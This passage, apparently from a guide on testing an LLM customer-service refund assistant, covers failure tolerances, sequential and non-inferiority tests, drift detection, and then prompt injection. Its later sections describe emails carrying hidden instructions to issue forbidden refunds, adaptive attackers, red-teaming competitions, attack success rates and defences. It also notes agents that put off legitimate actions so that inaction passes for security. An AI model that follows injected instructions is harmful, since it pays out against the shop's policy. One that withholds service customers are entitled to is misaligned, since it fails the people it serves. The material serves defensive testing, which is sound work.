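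The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 cases run ten times each, and every case either always passes or always fails. The shop then has 30 independent observations instead of 300, and the bound for refund questions in general is 9.5%. Bhardwaj adds that some providers store replies and reuse them for identical requests, and that a model can change partway through a test.

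Even with independent runs, the bound applies only to the kind of questions the shop sampled, not to questions about a new product line or inputs chosen by an attacker. It also assumes the grader's verdicts are correct. The shop's grader wrongly rejects 5% of good replies, so it would report about 15 failures in 300 runs of a perfect assistant. To test a 1% tolerance, the shop needs a better grader, or staff who reread the rejected replies and a large sample of the accepted ones.

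### Inconclusive results and stopping early

Two failures in 300 runs don't show that the failure rate is below 1%, but they don't show that it is above 1% either. AgentAssay, which Bhardwaj released in March 2026, has a third verdict for such results. It passes a case if the whole confidence interval for the pass rate is at or above the required level, fails it if the whole interval is below, and otherwise reports "inconclusive". Bhardwaj gives an example with a required pass rate of 85% and an agent that passes 90% of its runs:

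| Runs | Passes | Lower end of the interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% | inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 83% | inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85% | pass |

The agent is equally good in all three rows, but only the row with 200 runs has enough data to show it. The shop should decide beforehand what an inconclusive result means. When testing for false promises, it would be sensible to hold the release until more runs give a clear result, but for courtesy the shop could release the new prompt and keep monitoring the agent.

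Because every run costs money, AgentAssay can also check the evidence after each run and stop as soon as there is enough. It uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the shop wants to distinguish an acceptable pass rate of 90% from an unacceptable one of 80%. The shop accepts a 5% risk of failing a good assistant and a 10% risk of passing a bad one.

1. Start the score at 0.
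2. After a pass, add ln(0.80/0.90), which is −0.12. After a failure, add ln(0.20/0.10), which is +0.69.
3. Pass the assistant if the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25. Fail it if the score rises to ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89. Otherwise, run it again.

One failure counts as much as nearly six passes. Twenty passes in a row end the test, and so do five failures in a row. If the true pass rate is 90% or 80%, the test takes about 54 runs on average, compared with about 100 for a test of fixed size with the same risks. Bhardwaj gives 34 runs for the 80% case, but that doesn't match the formula in the same report. If the true rate is about 85%, the test takes around 80 runs because the results don't clearly favour either rate.

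In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing reduced the number of runs from 100 to 22 and the average cost of a check from 29 cents to 6. The experiments covered four models and three kinds of task, including customer support. Every agent passed every run, so the test always stopped at the earliest possible point. The 78% reduction in runs is therefore for agents that never fail, and the experiments don't show how well the method detects an agent that has got worse. Bhardwaj says tests with deliberately damaged agents are in preparation.

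AgentAssay also compares features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of tokens and steps. This comparison detected changes 86% of the time in the same experiments, where pass/fail results detected none. But a longer reply isn't necessarily worse, so when a change is detected, the replies still need to be checked to see whether they have got worse.

The "all green" problem can return even with careful statistics. If the shop tests 200 cases separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it should expect ten false alarms from an assistant that meets every requirement. AgentAssay fails the whole suite if any case fails, so it requires stronger evidence to fail each case when the suite has many.

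### Comparing a new version with the old one

After a change, the shop wants to know whether the assistant has got worse, even if it is still below every ceiling. It runs the old and new versions on the same 400 cases:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 338 | 22 |
| Old version fails | 18 | 22 |

The old version passed 90% of the cases and the new one 89%. The comparison depends only on the 40 cases where their verdicts differed, of which the old version passed 22 and the new one 18. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 64% of the time, so the difference isn't statistically significant.

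The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the new version is as good as the old one, because the test may be too small to detect a difference. If the shop had used only 20 cases, the new version could have failed four that the old one passed and passed one that the old one failed. That drop of 15 percentage points still wouldn't be significant. If a rule approves any change without a significant drop, testing fewer cases makes it more likely that a bad prompt will be approved.

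A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the new version is unacceptably worse and approves it only if the data rule that out, as *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains. The shop first sets a margin, the largest drop it would accept, here 3 percentage points. Then it calculates:

- The difference: (18 − 22) ÷ 400 = −1 point.
- The standard error: √(22 + 18 − (22 − 18)² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 = 1.58 points.
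- The one-sided 95% lower bound: −1 − 1.645 × 1.58 = −3.6 points.

The data are compatible with a drop of 3.6 points, which is more than the margin, so the shop doesn't approve the new version yet. If 1,600 cases gave the same proportions, the bound would be −2.3 points and the new version would pass. Testing both versions on the same cases reduces the standard error, which would have been 2.2 points with two separate sets of 400.

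An equivalence test is stricter, because it also rules out an improvement larger than the margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends it for claims that two systems perform the same, and advises basing the margin on something concrete instead of picking a round number. For example, *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used a margin of 3 points when comparing compressed coding models, because moving to a larger model gained at least 5.2 points. It also checked that its verdicts stayed the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) used 2 points, and recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than having a person review the decision.

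With enough data, a difference can be statistically significant and still be within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages for four models. None exceeded 4.8 points, so the models counted as equivalent under a margin of 10. That margin may be reasonable for puzzles, but a shop that used it for refund questions could approve a new prompt that gives one customer in twenty a wrong answer where the old prompt gave a correct one.

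Small losses can also add up. If five releases in a row each lose 2 points, each may pass when compared with the one before, but the assistant ends up 10 points worse. The shop can prevent this by also comparing every release with one fixed older version.

### Prompt improvements that made answers worse

Commey's experiments show why even a harmless-looking change needs such a comparison. In January 2026 he replaced task-specific prompts for Llama 3, a small open model, with a more elaborate prompt containing good general advice. The pass rate fell from 100% to 90% for extracting data and from 93% to 80% for answering with citations from a supplied text, but rose from 53% to 67% for following instructions.

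The tasks had only 20, 15 and 15 cases, so each of these percentage changes is a net difference of two cases. That is far too few to rule out chance, so the January results alone don't establish that the new prompt did any harm.

A later version of the experiment is more convincing. It used 30 cases per task, two models and several prompts. The table gives the number of cases passed with a basic prompt, with generic rules added to the user's message, and with the full "improved" system prompt:

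| | Basic | Generic rules | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Llama 3, citations | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5, citations | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 |

The full prompt had seemed to hurt extraction in January, but in the larger test it helped a lot. That test required the whole reply to be valid JSON, and with the basic prompt the models often added explanations or formatting around the JSON.

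The generic rules barely changed Qwen 2.5's total, from 50 to 48 of 90 cases, but extraction gained 18 cases and citations lost 17. The full prompt raised the total to 65, while citations fell by ten. A team that compared only totals would have approved the full prompt, so it should set a separate margin for each task whose failures matter.

The experiment is limited because Commey ran each case once, wrote the prompts and checks himself, and generated many of the cases from templates, so they aren't fully independent. The new prompts also did some good, since the full prompt passed more cases than the basic one in half of the table's rows.

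### Detecting drift

Sometimes a provider changes the model even though the shop has changed nothing. To tell whether behaviour has drifted, the shop needs to know how much its measurements vary when the model stays the same.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) describes such a check, built in September for methods that make models cheaper to run. The unmodified model answers every prompt twice, and a grading model rates all the replies from 1 to 7. Because both sets of replies come from the same model, the true difference between them is zero, and any measured difference is noise or a fault in the setup. Over 220 prompts, the measured difference was −0.05 points, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.08.

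Before the run, Kaplan had set ±0.3 points as the largest difference that wouldn't matter. Storing the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 kept the difference within that range. At 3 bits, the loss was 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems but 1.1 points on multi-step mathematics problems. More precision requires more prompts, and narrowing the interval from about ±0.11 to ±0.05 would take about 1,100 prompts.

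*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) applied the method to tendencies such as seeking unnecessary resources, accepting human oversight and refusing harmful requests. To create drift, Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice in which the share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. Each model version answered every question twice. On the questions about seeking resources, the 95% interval for the difference between the two sets of answers excluded zero for two of 40 versions, the number expected by chance.

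The test used 30 questions on that subject, each worded in six ways. Kaplan treats the 30 questions, rather than the 180 wordings, as independent because answers to rewordings of one question tend to agree. The test could detect a drift of about 3 percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B when the model reasoned before answering, but in models that answered directly, the drift had to reach 6.5 to 11 points. Rare failures are even harder to compare. A tester needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to distinguish a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%.

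When 75% of the training answers were harmful, Qwen appeared unchanged with reasoning on, and any drift was within ±3 points. With reasoning off, the same trained model's rate of acceptable answers was 30 points lower. A finding of no change therefore applies only to the settings tested, and a shop that turns off reasoning to save money needs a new test.

The October bounds are weaker evidence than the September ones because Kaplan didn't fix them before measuring. He reports the smallest range that contains each 90% interval, so readers decide whether it is small enough after seeing the result. The ±3 points also don't include differences between servers, which alone reached about 3 points.

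The shop can copy the easiest part of this method by running its current assistant twice on the same cases before it tests a new one. If the two results differ by 4 points, a 4-point drop in the new version isn't enough to show that it is worse.

### Does a tolerance license known failures?

With a tolerance of 1%, the shop accepts in advance that about 20 customers a month may receive a false promise. An equality suite appears to set a higher standard, because every test has to pass. A customer who received a false promise could fairly ask why the shop released an assistant it expected to make some.

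One reply is that equality suites never showed that failures were absent. If `refund_amount` contains the `<` error, the test for day 12 still passes while every customer on day 30 is denied a refund. Nobody measured that failure rate or agreed to it. Chromium's retry rule also lets intermittent crashes through without anyone deciding how many are acceptable. A tolerance at least expresses the risk as a number that people can dispute.

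This reply works for failures that nobody has found yet, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place. A programmer who discovers the `<` error corrects it rather than accepting one wrong day in 30 as within tolerance. The shop should likewise read each of the assistant's failures and fix any cause it can identify. A case that fails repeatedly needs attention even when the overall failure rate is below the ceiling.

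The objection also exposes a weakness in how the shop chose its 1% tolerance. The shop counted its own loss of $1,600 a month but left out the time and trouble of customers who planned around money they never received. Counting that harm would lower the tolerance.

No number of runs can establish a failure rate of zero. If the shop can't tolerate a single forbidden refund, the refund tool's code has to reject any order older than 30 days regardless of the model's output, and an equality test can check that it does.

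## Testing against an attacker

So far, the test inputs have been questions that customers might ask. To test the assistant against someone who will try any text to get a refund on a two-month-old order, the shop needs different inputs and a measure other than the average failure rate.

### From the average to the worst case

Let *f*(*x*) be the chance that the assistant issues a forbidden refund after message *x*, and let *P*(*x*) be the share of ordinary messages that consist of *x*. An ordinary test estimates an average:

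average failure rate = sum of *P*(*x*) × *f*(*x*) over all messages *x*

An attacker doesn't pick messages according to *P*. They follow a strategy, which is a plan for what to send first and how to change it after each reply. For an attacker with budget *b*, the shop needs to know:

worst result(*b*) = the highest chance of reaching the attacker's goal, over all strategies that cost at most *b*

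Suppose an assistant handles every ordinary message correctly but always pays when a message contains one odd phrase that no customer would write. Its average failure rate on ordinary messages is zero, so it rightly passes a test with a 1% tolerance. But an attacker who knows the phrase can make it pay with a single email. A second assistant pays by mistake in 1% of runs, whatever the message says. It is worse for the shop's everyday business but much safer against that email.

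The definition includes the budget because an attacker who has to find the phrase by trial and error may fail with 20 emails and succeed with 20,000. A bigger budget never lowers the worst result, since the attacker doesn't have to use all of it.

The worst result is also harder to measure than the average. A tester can't try every attack, so the most successful one they find shows only that the worst result is at least that bad.

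### An instruction hidden in an email

Suppose the shop lets the assistant handle its inbox. The assistant reads each email, looks up the order, and then replies or calls the refund tool. A customer with a 60-day-old order sends a normal question, but the email also tells the assistant to issue a refund. The shop only wanted the email answered, but the assistant may follow the instruction.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker redirects a model by hiding instructions in material it reads. This can work because a model that answers a shop's email receives the shop's system prompt and the customer's message as one sequence of tokens. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares it to an older attack on databases, in which a program pasted a user's text into a command and the database executed part of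 that text. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the text separately. But natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from information, and models learn in training to follow instructions wherever they appear.

In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user tries to persuade the model to do something its developer forbids, and a refusal is often the right response. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that under prompt injection the user's own task is still legitimate. The assistant should ignore the hidden instruction and still answer the question about the order.

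Before testing, the shop has to write down which attacker it means. Such a statement is called a threat model:

| | Attacker of the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Goal | A refund on an order more than 30 days old |
| Knowledge | The refund policy, the system prompt and the design of the defences, but no passwords |
| Access | Can send emails and read the replies, but can't change the prompt, the code or the order database |
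| Budget | 200 emails and $50 |

Security researchers traditionally assume that an attacker knows a system's design, so that a defence doesn't depend on keeping the design secret. He et al. likewise assume that the attacker in this table knows everything about the system except secret credentials.

How much access an attacker has to the model also matters. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish attackers who can inspect the model's internal numbers, those who see the probabilities of its outputs, and those who see only the text. A shop that rents a closed model mostly faces the last group. If it runs an open model, an attacker can download the same one and practise on it without the shop noticing.

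The attacker's budget is the hardest entry to justify. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how long it resists attack. The shop can reasonably set a limit, since an attacker who spends $500 to obtain one $80 refund loses money. But if the same text works on 50 old orders, the attack is worth $4,000, and a $50 limit is too low.

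### Why a high pass rate doesn't show security

The case against relying on the pass rate has three premises:

1. The attacker chooses the inputs.
2. The attacker can try again and learn from each failure.
3. One success can be enough.

If all three premises hold, an assistant that passes 99.9% of tests with ordinary questions may still fail against most determined attackers. But each premise is open to an objection.

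Even if messages that trigger a forbidden refund are so rare that none appears among 10,000 ordinary ones, an attacker may still find one, because real attackers start from texts that have worked elsewhere and adjust them rather than typing at random. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents with prompt injections collected mostly from real websites. Unmodified, the injections worked against GPT-5.5 on 0.49% of 1,024 tasks. When an automated attacker could revise each injection in response to the agent's behaviour, with up to 64 attempts in total, the figure rose to 65%.

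Trying again costs money, and the shop can block a sender after a few suspicious emails. This objection is partly right, and it is a reason to measure the cost of attacks as well as their success. *SecPO* (2026) reports both for an automated attack on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, first without a defence and then with each of two kinds of protective training:

| Defence | Successful attacks, out of 80 | Average queries per success | Average cost per success |
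|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 26 | $0.88 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 63 | 109 | $5.92 |
| SecPO | 7 | 227 | $34.90 |

Meta-SecAlign hardly changed the number of successes but made each one almost seven times as expensive. The usual success rate hides this difference because it counts a success after one query the same as one that used the whole budget, as *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out. The $34.90 for SecPO is less than the price of the headphones, but it is a rough figure. It comes from seven attacks with a median cost of $13.20 and leaves out spending on failed attacks. Blocking senders lowers an attacker's budget, which the threat model should reflect, but a patient attacker can open new accounts.

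One success can be enough for an attacker. If the assistant emails a stranger the addresses of all the shop's customers, the shop can't take them back. A single $80 refund is a smaller loss, and it won't ruin a shop that already tolerates about 20 false promises a month. But the shop based that tolerance on how often ordinary customers run into a failure by chance, and an attacker who finds a text that works can use it again on purpose.

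A high pass rate is therefore still weak evidence of security, but that doesn't mean every system with a high pass rate is easy to attack. Somebody has to attack a system to find out how easy it is.

### What a fixed list of attacks can show

The easiest way to attack a system is to run a list of known attacks. One success is enough to show that the system is vulnerable, without further statistics. If every attack fails, the tester has learned only that these texts fail. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains that breaking a system shows it is insecure, but no observation can show that nobody will ever break it. Herley had used a six-character password at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident, which could mean that the password was secure or only that nobody had guessed it yet.

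A fixed list represents what He et al. call a static attacker, who writes the text in advance and never queries the target system. An adaptive attacker revises the text after seeing how the system responds.

CAISI showed in January 2025 that attacks developed for a particular model can succeed far more often than existing ones. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, it tested agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a recent model, in simulated office, banking, travel and chat environments. The strongest attack from the existing collection succeeded in 11% of scenarios. CAISI and the British AI institute then developed attacks for this model on some of the office tasks and tried them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although nobody had designed them for those.

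Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in published defences. They attacked 12, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, while a static attack succeeded in none. The researchers used whichever attack seemed most promising for each defence. This is the right way to estimate the worst case, but it means the results don't show which defence is best.

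He and colleagues report a smaller gap. For each defence of a small open model, they took the most successful attack of each type. The average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Part of this gap may come from the choice of cases, because they ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

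*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a three-week public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with government institutes and AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. Participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to conceal what had happened.

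Participants breached every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably safer, as CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also notes.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound because real attackers usually know less about the conversation and the tools. That bound is reasonable for attackers as skilled as the participants, but someone with more skill or money might exceed it by finding attacks that the participants missed.

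The competition also shows that the usefulness of a list of attacks depends on which model they were collected on. The researchers reran a selection of successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on every other model, but none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. If a strong model resists attacks collected on a weak one, that is therefore very weak evidence that it is secure.

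An attack success rate also means little without its unit. Participants submitted 67,634 of their attempts for judging, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of the attempts but 12.8% of the submissions. Published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 vary even more. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment in its browser tests and reported the share of attacks that succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from another Gray Swan benchmark, for one attempt and for up to 100.

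| What the rate counts | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Attempts in the competition | 0.5% |
| Competition scenarios that someone broke at least once | 35% (13 of 37) |
| Attacks in Anthropic's browser tests, model alone | 8.0% |
| The same, with improved safeguards around the model | 1.4% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, up to 100 attempts | 63% |

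The attacks and settings also differ, so the unit doesn't explain the whole range. But a company could choose a true figure to make the model look either safe or dangerous.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how a difference in units can produce a false conclusion. In an earlier study of jailbreaks, one method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 replies to choose from for each harmful request and the second had one. If each reply has only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time, so the comparison can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain requests, with no attack, to an old model 50 times each, and got at least one harmful reply for 83% of the requests. In another study, which used a different grader, the best of 17 methods had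 reached 88% on that model.

Their remedy is to define, before measuring, what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have, and under what conditions the attacker works. One of those conditions is the number of attempts, which can change the result. In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues reported in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that, with the defences outside the model switched off, the most robust of seven models withstood attack in 87% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 queries and in 66% with up to 320.

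### Two hundred attempts at 0.5% each

A success rate of 0.5% per attempt sounds low. But the attacker in the shop's threat model can send 200 emails, and if each has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the formula for at least one success in *k* runs gives:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 63%

If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who sends 25 emails has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures are useful as a warning, but they depend on the attempts being independent, which they usually aren't.

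The true figure can be much lower, because some scenarios are easy and others are nearly impossible. If an attack always succeeds on one scenario in 200 and never on the other 199, the average success rate per attempt is still 0.5%, but 200 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario also have only a 0.5% chance of success. Something like this happened in the competition. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. If the attempts had been evenly spread and independent, participants should have broken about 30 scenarios (80%), but they broke 13.

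CAISI's January 2025 tests had a similar result. Its staff repeated attacks with five different goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost 100%. The averages also combine goals of very different severity, such as sending a harmless email and running a malicious program. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each goal separately as well.

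The true figure can also be much higher, because attackers learn. Repeating the same text gives the model's random draws another chance, while revising it can raise the chance itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' results contain both effects. The third column below shows what 64 independent attempts would achieve at the success rate of the original injections, and the last shows what the adaptive attacker achieved:

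| Target model | Original injection | 64 independent attempts | Up to 64 adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |

For Claude Sonnet 5, the calculation greatly overstates the danger, probably because the model resists on many tasks no matter how often the attacker tries. For GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2, it understates the danger because the revised injections were far better than the originals. The calculation is close for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, probably because the two effects happen to cancel out. The original injections also ranked the models wrongly. Claude Sonnet 5 looked more than three times as vulnerable as Kimi K2 but turned out to be much more robust.

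So no formula can replace running the attack. If the threat model allows 200 emails, the tester should let an adaptive attacker send 200 emails and report the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds.

### Checking whether the refund went out

To decide whether an attack succeeded, the shop doesn't need to judge the assistant's wording. It can look at the account:

```python
before = total_refunded(old_order)
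run_assistant(attack_email)
assert total_refunded(old_order) == before
```

This is an equality test, and it works here for the same reason it worked for `refund_amount`. The assistant can refuse in many ways, but every correct refusal leaves the amount paid out on that order unchanged.

*AgentDojo* (2024), the benchmark that CAISI used, judges attacks this way. It records the simulated emails, accounts and bookings, and after each run it checks that record to see whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the example of checking whether money was transferred, and notes that such checks avoid the unreliability of model graders.

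The tester still has to choose what to compare. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests another defence on AgentDojo, has a strict rule that counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's goal with the required details. If the shop's rule looked for a refund of exactly $80, an assistant that paid $79 would pass the test. Comparing the total before and after would catch a payment of any amount.

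Some harms, such as a false promise in a reply, don't change any record, so the shop still needs a grader to catch them. In the competition, 32 of the 41 scenarios used both a program that checked the agent's actions and a model that graded its final reply. Seven used only the program, and two used only the model.

As with ordinary pass rates, a grader that makes different mistakes on two systems can distort the comparison between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each system, and the grader judges 80% of each system's replies correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring.

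An attack success rate of zero also proves nothing if the agent could never have done what the attacker wanted. AgentDojo therefore also gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to see whether it can do the task. Narisetty and colleagues needed this check when a small model with no defence resisted every attack in the office environment. The model could achieve three of the six goals when asked directly, so at least some of the attacks were possible, but it ignored the injected instructions while reading and summarising. The shop could make the same check by asking its assistant to refund a recent order. If the assistant can't issue even that refund, the failure of refund attacks against it isn't evidence of security.

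### A secure assistant that does nothing

An assistant that never calls the refund tool is completely safe from attackers who want refunds, and useless to customers who are entitled to them. He and colleagues therefore report three rates together:

- Attack success: the share of attacked runs in which the attacker reaches the goal.
- Usefulness under attack: the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task.
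- Usefulness without an attack: the share of normal runs in which it completes the task.

The middle rate is easy to forget. If the assistant detects a hidden instruction and stops working, the attack fails, but the customer's request also goes unfulfilled. This is unfair to the customer when a third party planted the instruction, for instance in a courier's delivery note.

An attack success rate can be low because the agent hesitates to act. *Render Before Reading* describes trials in which no attack succeeded, but the records showed that the agent had often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The researchers then used a prompt that encouraged the agent to act on its own, so that inaction was less likely to be mistaken for security.

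Detectors that screen incoming text have a similar drawback. Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave 16 models equal numbers of harmless and attacked web pages. Judging by the pages' HTML, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of the attacks but also flagged 14% of the harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% of the harmless pages but caught about 80% of the attacks. At GPT-6 Astra's false alarm rate, a shop that receives 2,000 honest emails a month would hold back about 290 of them. A small detector that the researchers trained for this task caught 98% of the attacks and flagged 1.4% of the harmless pages, although its test pages came from the same collection as its training pages.

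A model that can identify an attack in a test can still follow it during a task. In 74% of the cases where a model in this experiment followed an injection during a task, the same model had identified that page as an attack in a separate test. So the shop can't treat the underlying model's ability to spot injections as proof that its assistant is safe.

### Training the model or limiting the tool

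Developers can defend the assistant by training the model to ignore hidden instructions or by writing ordinary code that restricts what the assistant can do.

Training has made a large difference. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tested. On a more general Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. These results are the best evidence against the view that attackers will always get through. Still, 129 scenarios without a breach are compatible with a true success rate of about 2.3% for similar scenarios and attackers, and they are weaker evidence about harder scenarios or better attackers.

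A model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

For forbidden refunds, checking the order's age in the refund tool's code gives a much stronger guarantee:

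```python
def issue_refund(order):
    amount = refund_amount(order.price, order.days_since_purchase)
    if amount > 0:
        pay(order.customer, amount)
```

The tool takes the price and purchase date from the shop's database, so it pays nothing for the 60-day-old order, whatever an attacker persuades the model to request. The worst result for this goal is therefore zero at any budget, and the shop can check the rule with a few equality tests instead of searching for the best attack. The rule doesn't make the system less useful, since the policy already forbids those refunds.

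The guarantee depends on the threat model, which is the set of assumptions about what an attacker can and can't do. If attackers can alter the purchase date, or if the assistant also has a tool for issuing gift cards, the rule doesn't stop them. Herley makes this point about security proofs in general, since they all begin with such assumptions.

Limits for a more general agent are harder to write and can cost a lot of usefulness. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that sells such defences, tested Progent, a program that checks every tool call against a set of permissions. They used a small open model and averaged three runs:

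| | No defence | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent stopped most of the attacks, but the agent completed far fewer of its tasks overall. Its completion rate fell from 47.5% to 20.8% in the chat environment and stayed at 31.9% in the banking environment. Narisetty and colleagues cite a smaller drop for CaMeL, a stricter system, which completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

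The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one, which may mean it was a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues wrote it by hand from a single template, and they acknowledge that a stronger one might get through. A language model also writes and updates Progent's permissions, which is a weak point that `issue_refund` doesn't have. The experiment fits the idea that limits in code are harder to beat than training, but it is too small to establish this.

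Limits on actions also don't stop every attack. The assistant has to act on customers' emails, because honest customers use them to request refunds, so the code can't ignore everything an email requests. An attacker can still try to trigger actions that the rules allow, such as a refund on a recent order that the customer never sent back. The refund tool's code can block forbidden payments, but it can't stop the assistant from writing, "We'll refund your headphones on Monday." To prevent forbidden promises like this, the shop depends on the model, its grader and people who keep trying to break both.

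## Combining the checks in one test suite

The shop now has equality tests, a rubric, tolerances for failure and an attack test, and it has to combine their results into a single decision before each release. Equality tests are the cheapest and have the clearest results, so the shop should first find out how much of the assistant they can cover.

### Three layers of the assistant

Ma and colleagues divide an application like this one into three layers:

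- Ordinary code, such as the refund tool, the order lookup and the code that retries a failed request.
- Prompt assembly, which combines the system prompt, the customer's message and the order record into the text that the model reads.
- The model itself, with its settings.

Broadly, they would keep conventional tests for the ordinary code, adapt them for prompt assembly and add new kinds of test for the model. Applied to the refund assistant, each layer needs some of all three:

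| | Tested exactly | Reinterpreted | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Refund amounts, reading of tool calls, retries | End-to-end tests check the payout instead of the reply's text | The caller is a model, which may request the same refund twice |
| Prompt assembly | The prompt contains the current policy and only this customer's order | Coverage counts kinds of question instead of lines of code | Earlier messages may distort later answers |
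| Model | Rulings that have one right value | Regression tests compare pass rates instead of texts | Rubric grading and attacks |

Developers can test the code and the prompts exactly by replacing the model with a stand-in that returns fixed replies. Programmers call this mocking, and *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) applies it to agents. Suppose a customer is entitled to $80 and the stand-in requests the refund twice:

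```python
fake = FakeModel(["refund()", "refund()", "Your refund is on its way."])
run_assistant(email, model=fake)
assert total_refunded(order) == 80
```

The refund tool from the previous section fails this test. It checks the order's age but not whether the shop has already paid, so the total comes to $160. The test needs no grader and no repeated runs. It can't measure how often the real model would request a refund twice, but that matters much less once the code blocks a second payment.

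Some faults appear only when the layers work together. Suppose the order lookup swaps day and month, reading 4 March as 3 April, so that a 40-day-old order looks 10 days old. `refund_amount` calculates correctly from the age it receives, the prompt contains the right customer's order, and the model reasonably approves the refund. Only a test that starts from the original order and checks the payout will catch the mistake.

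*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) divides the tests differently, with one layer for guardrails and another that includes what the user sees. The second layer would remind the shop to check that its website doesn't display "Refund approved" above a refusal.

Most teams test their ordinary code but test much less for attacks. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 popular open-source agent projects. It found conventional tests in 87.3% of them, tests related to security or safety in 60.5%, and evaluations or similar trials of the agent's behaviour in 49.7%. Only eight projects (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection or other adversarial input. Some developers may keep their attack tests private, so the true share could be higher.

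### The suite for the refund assistant

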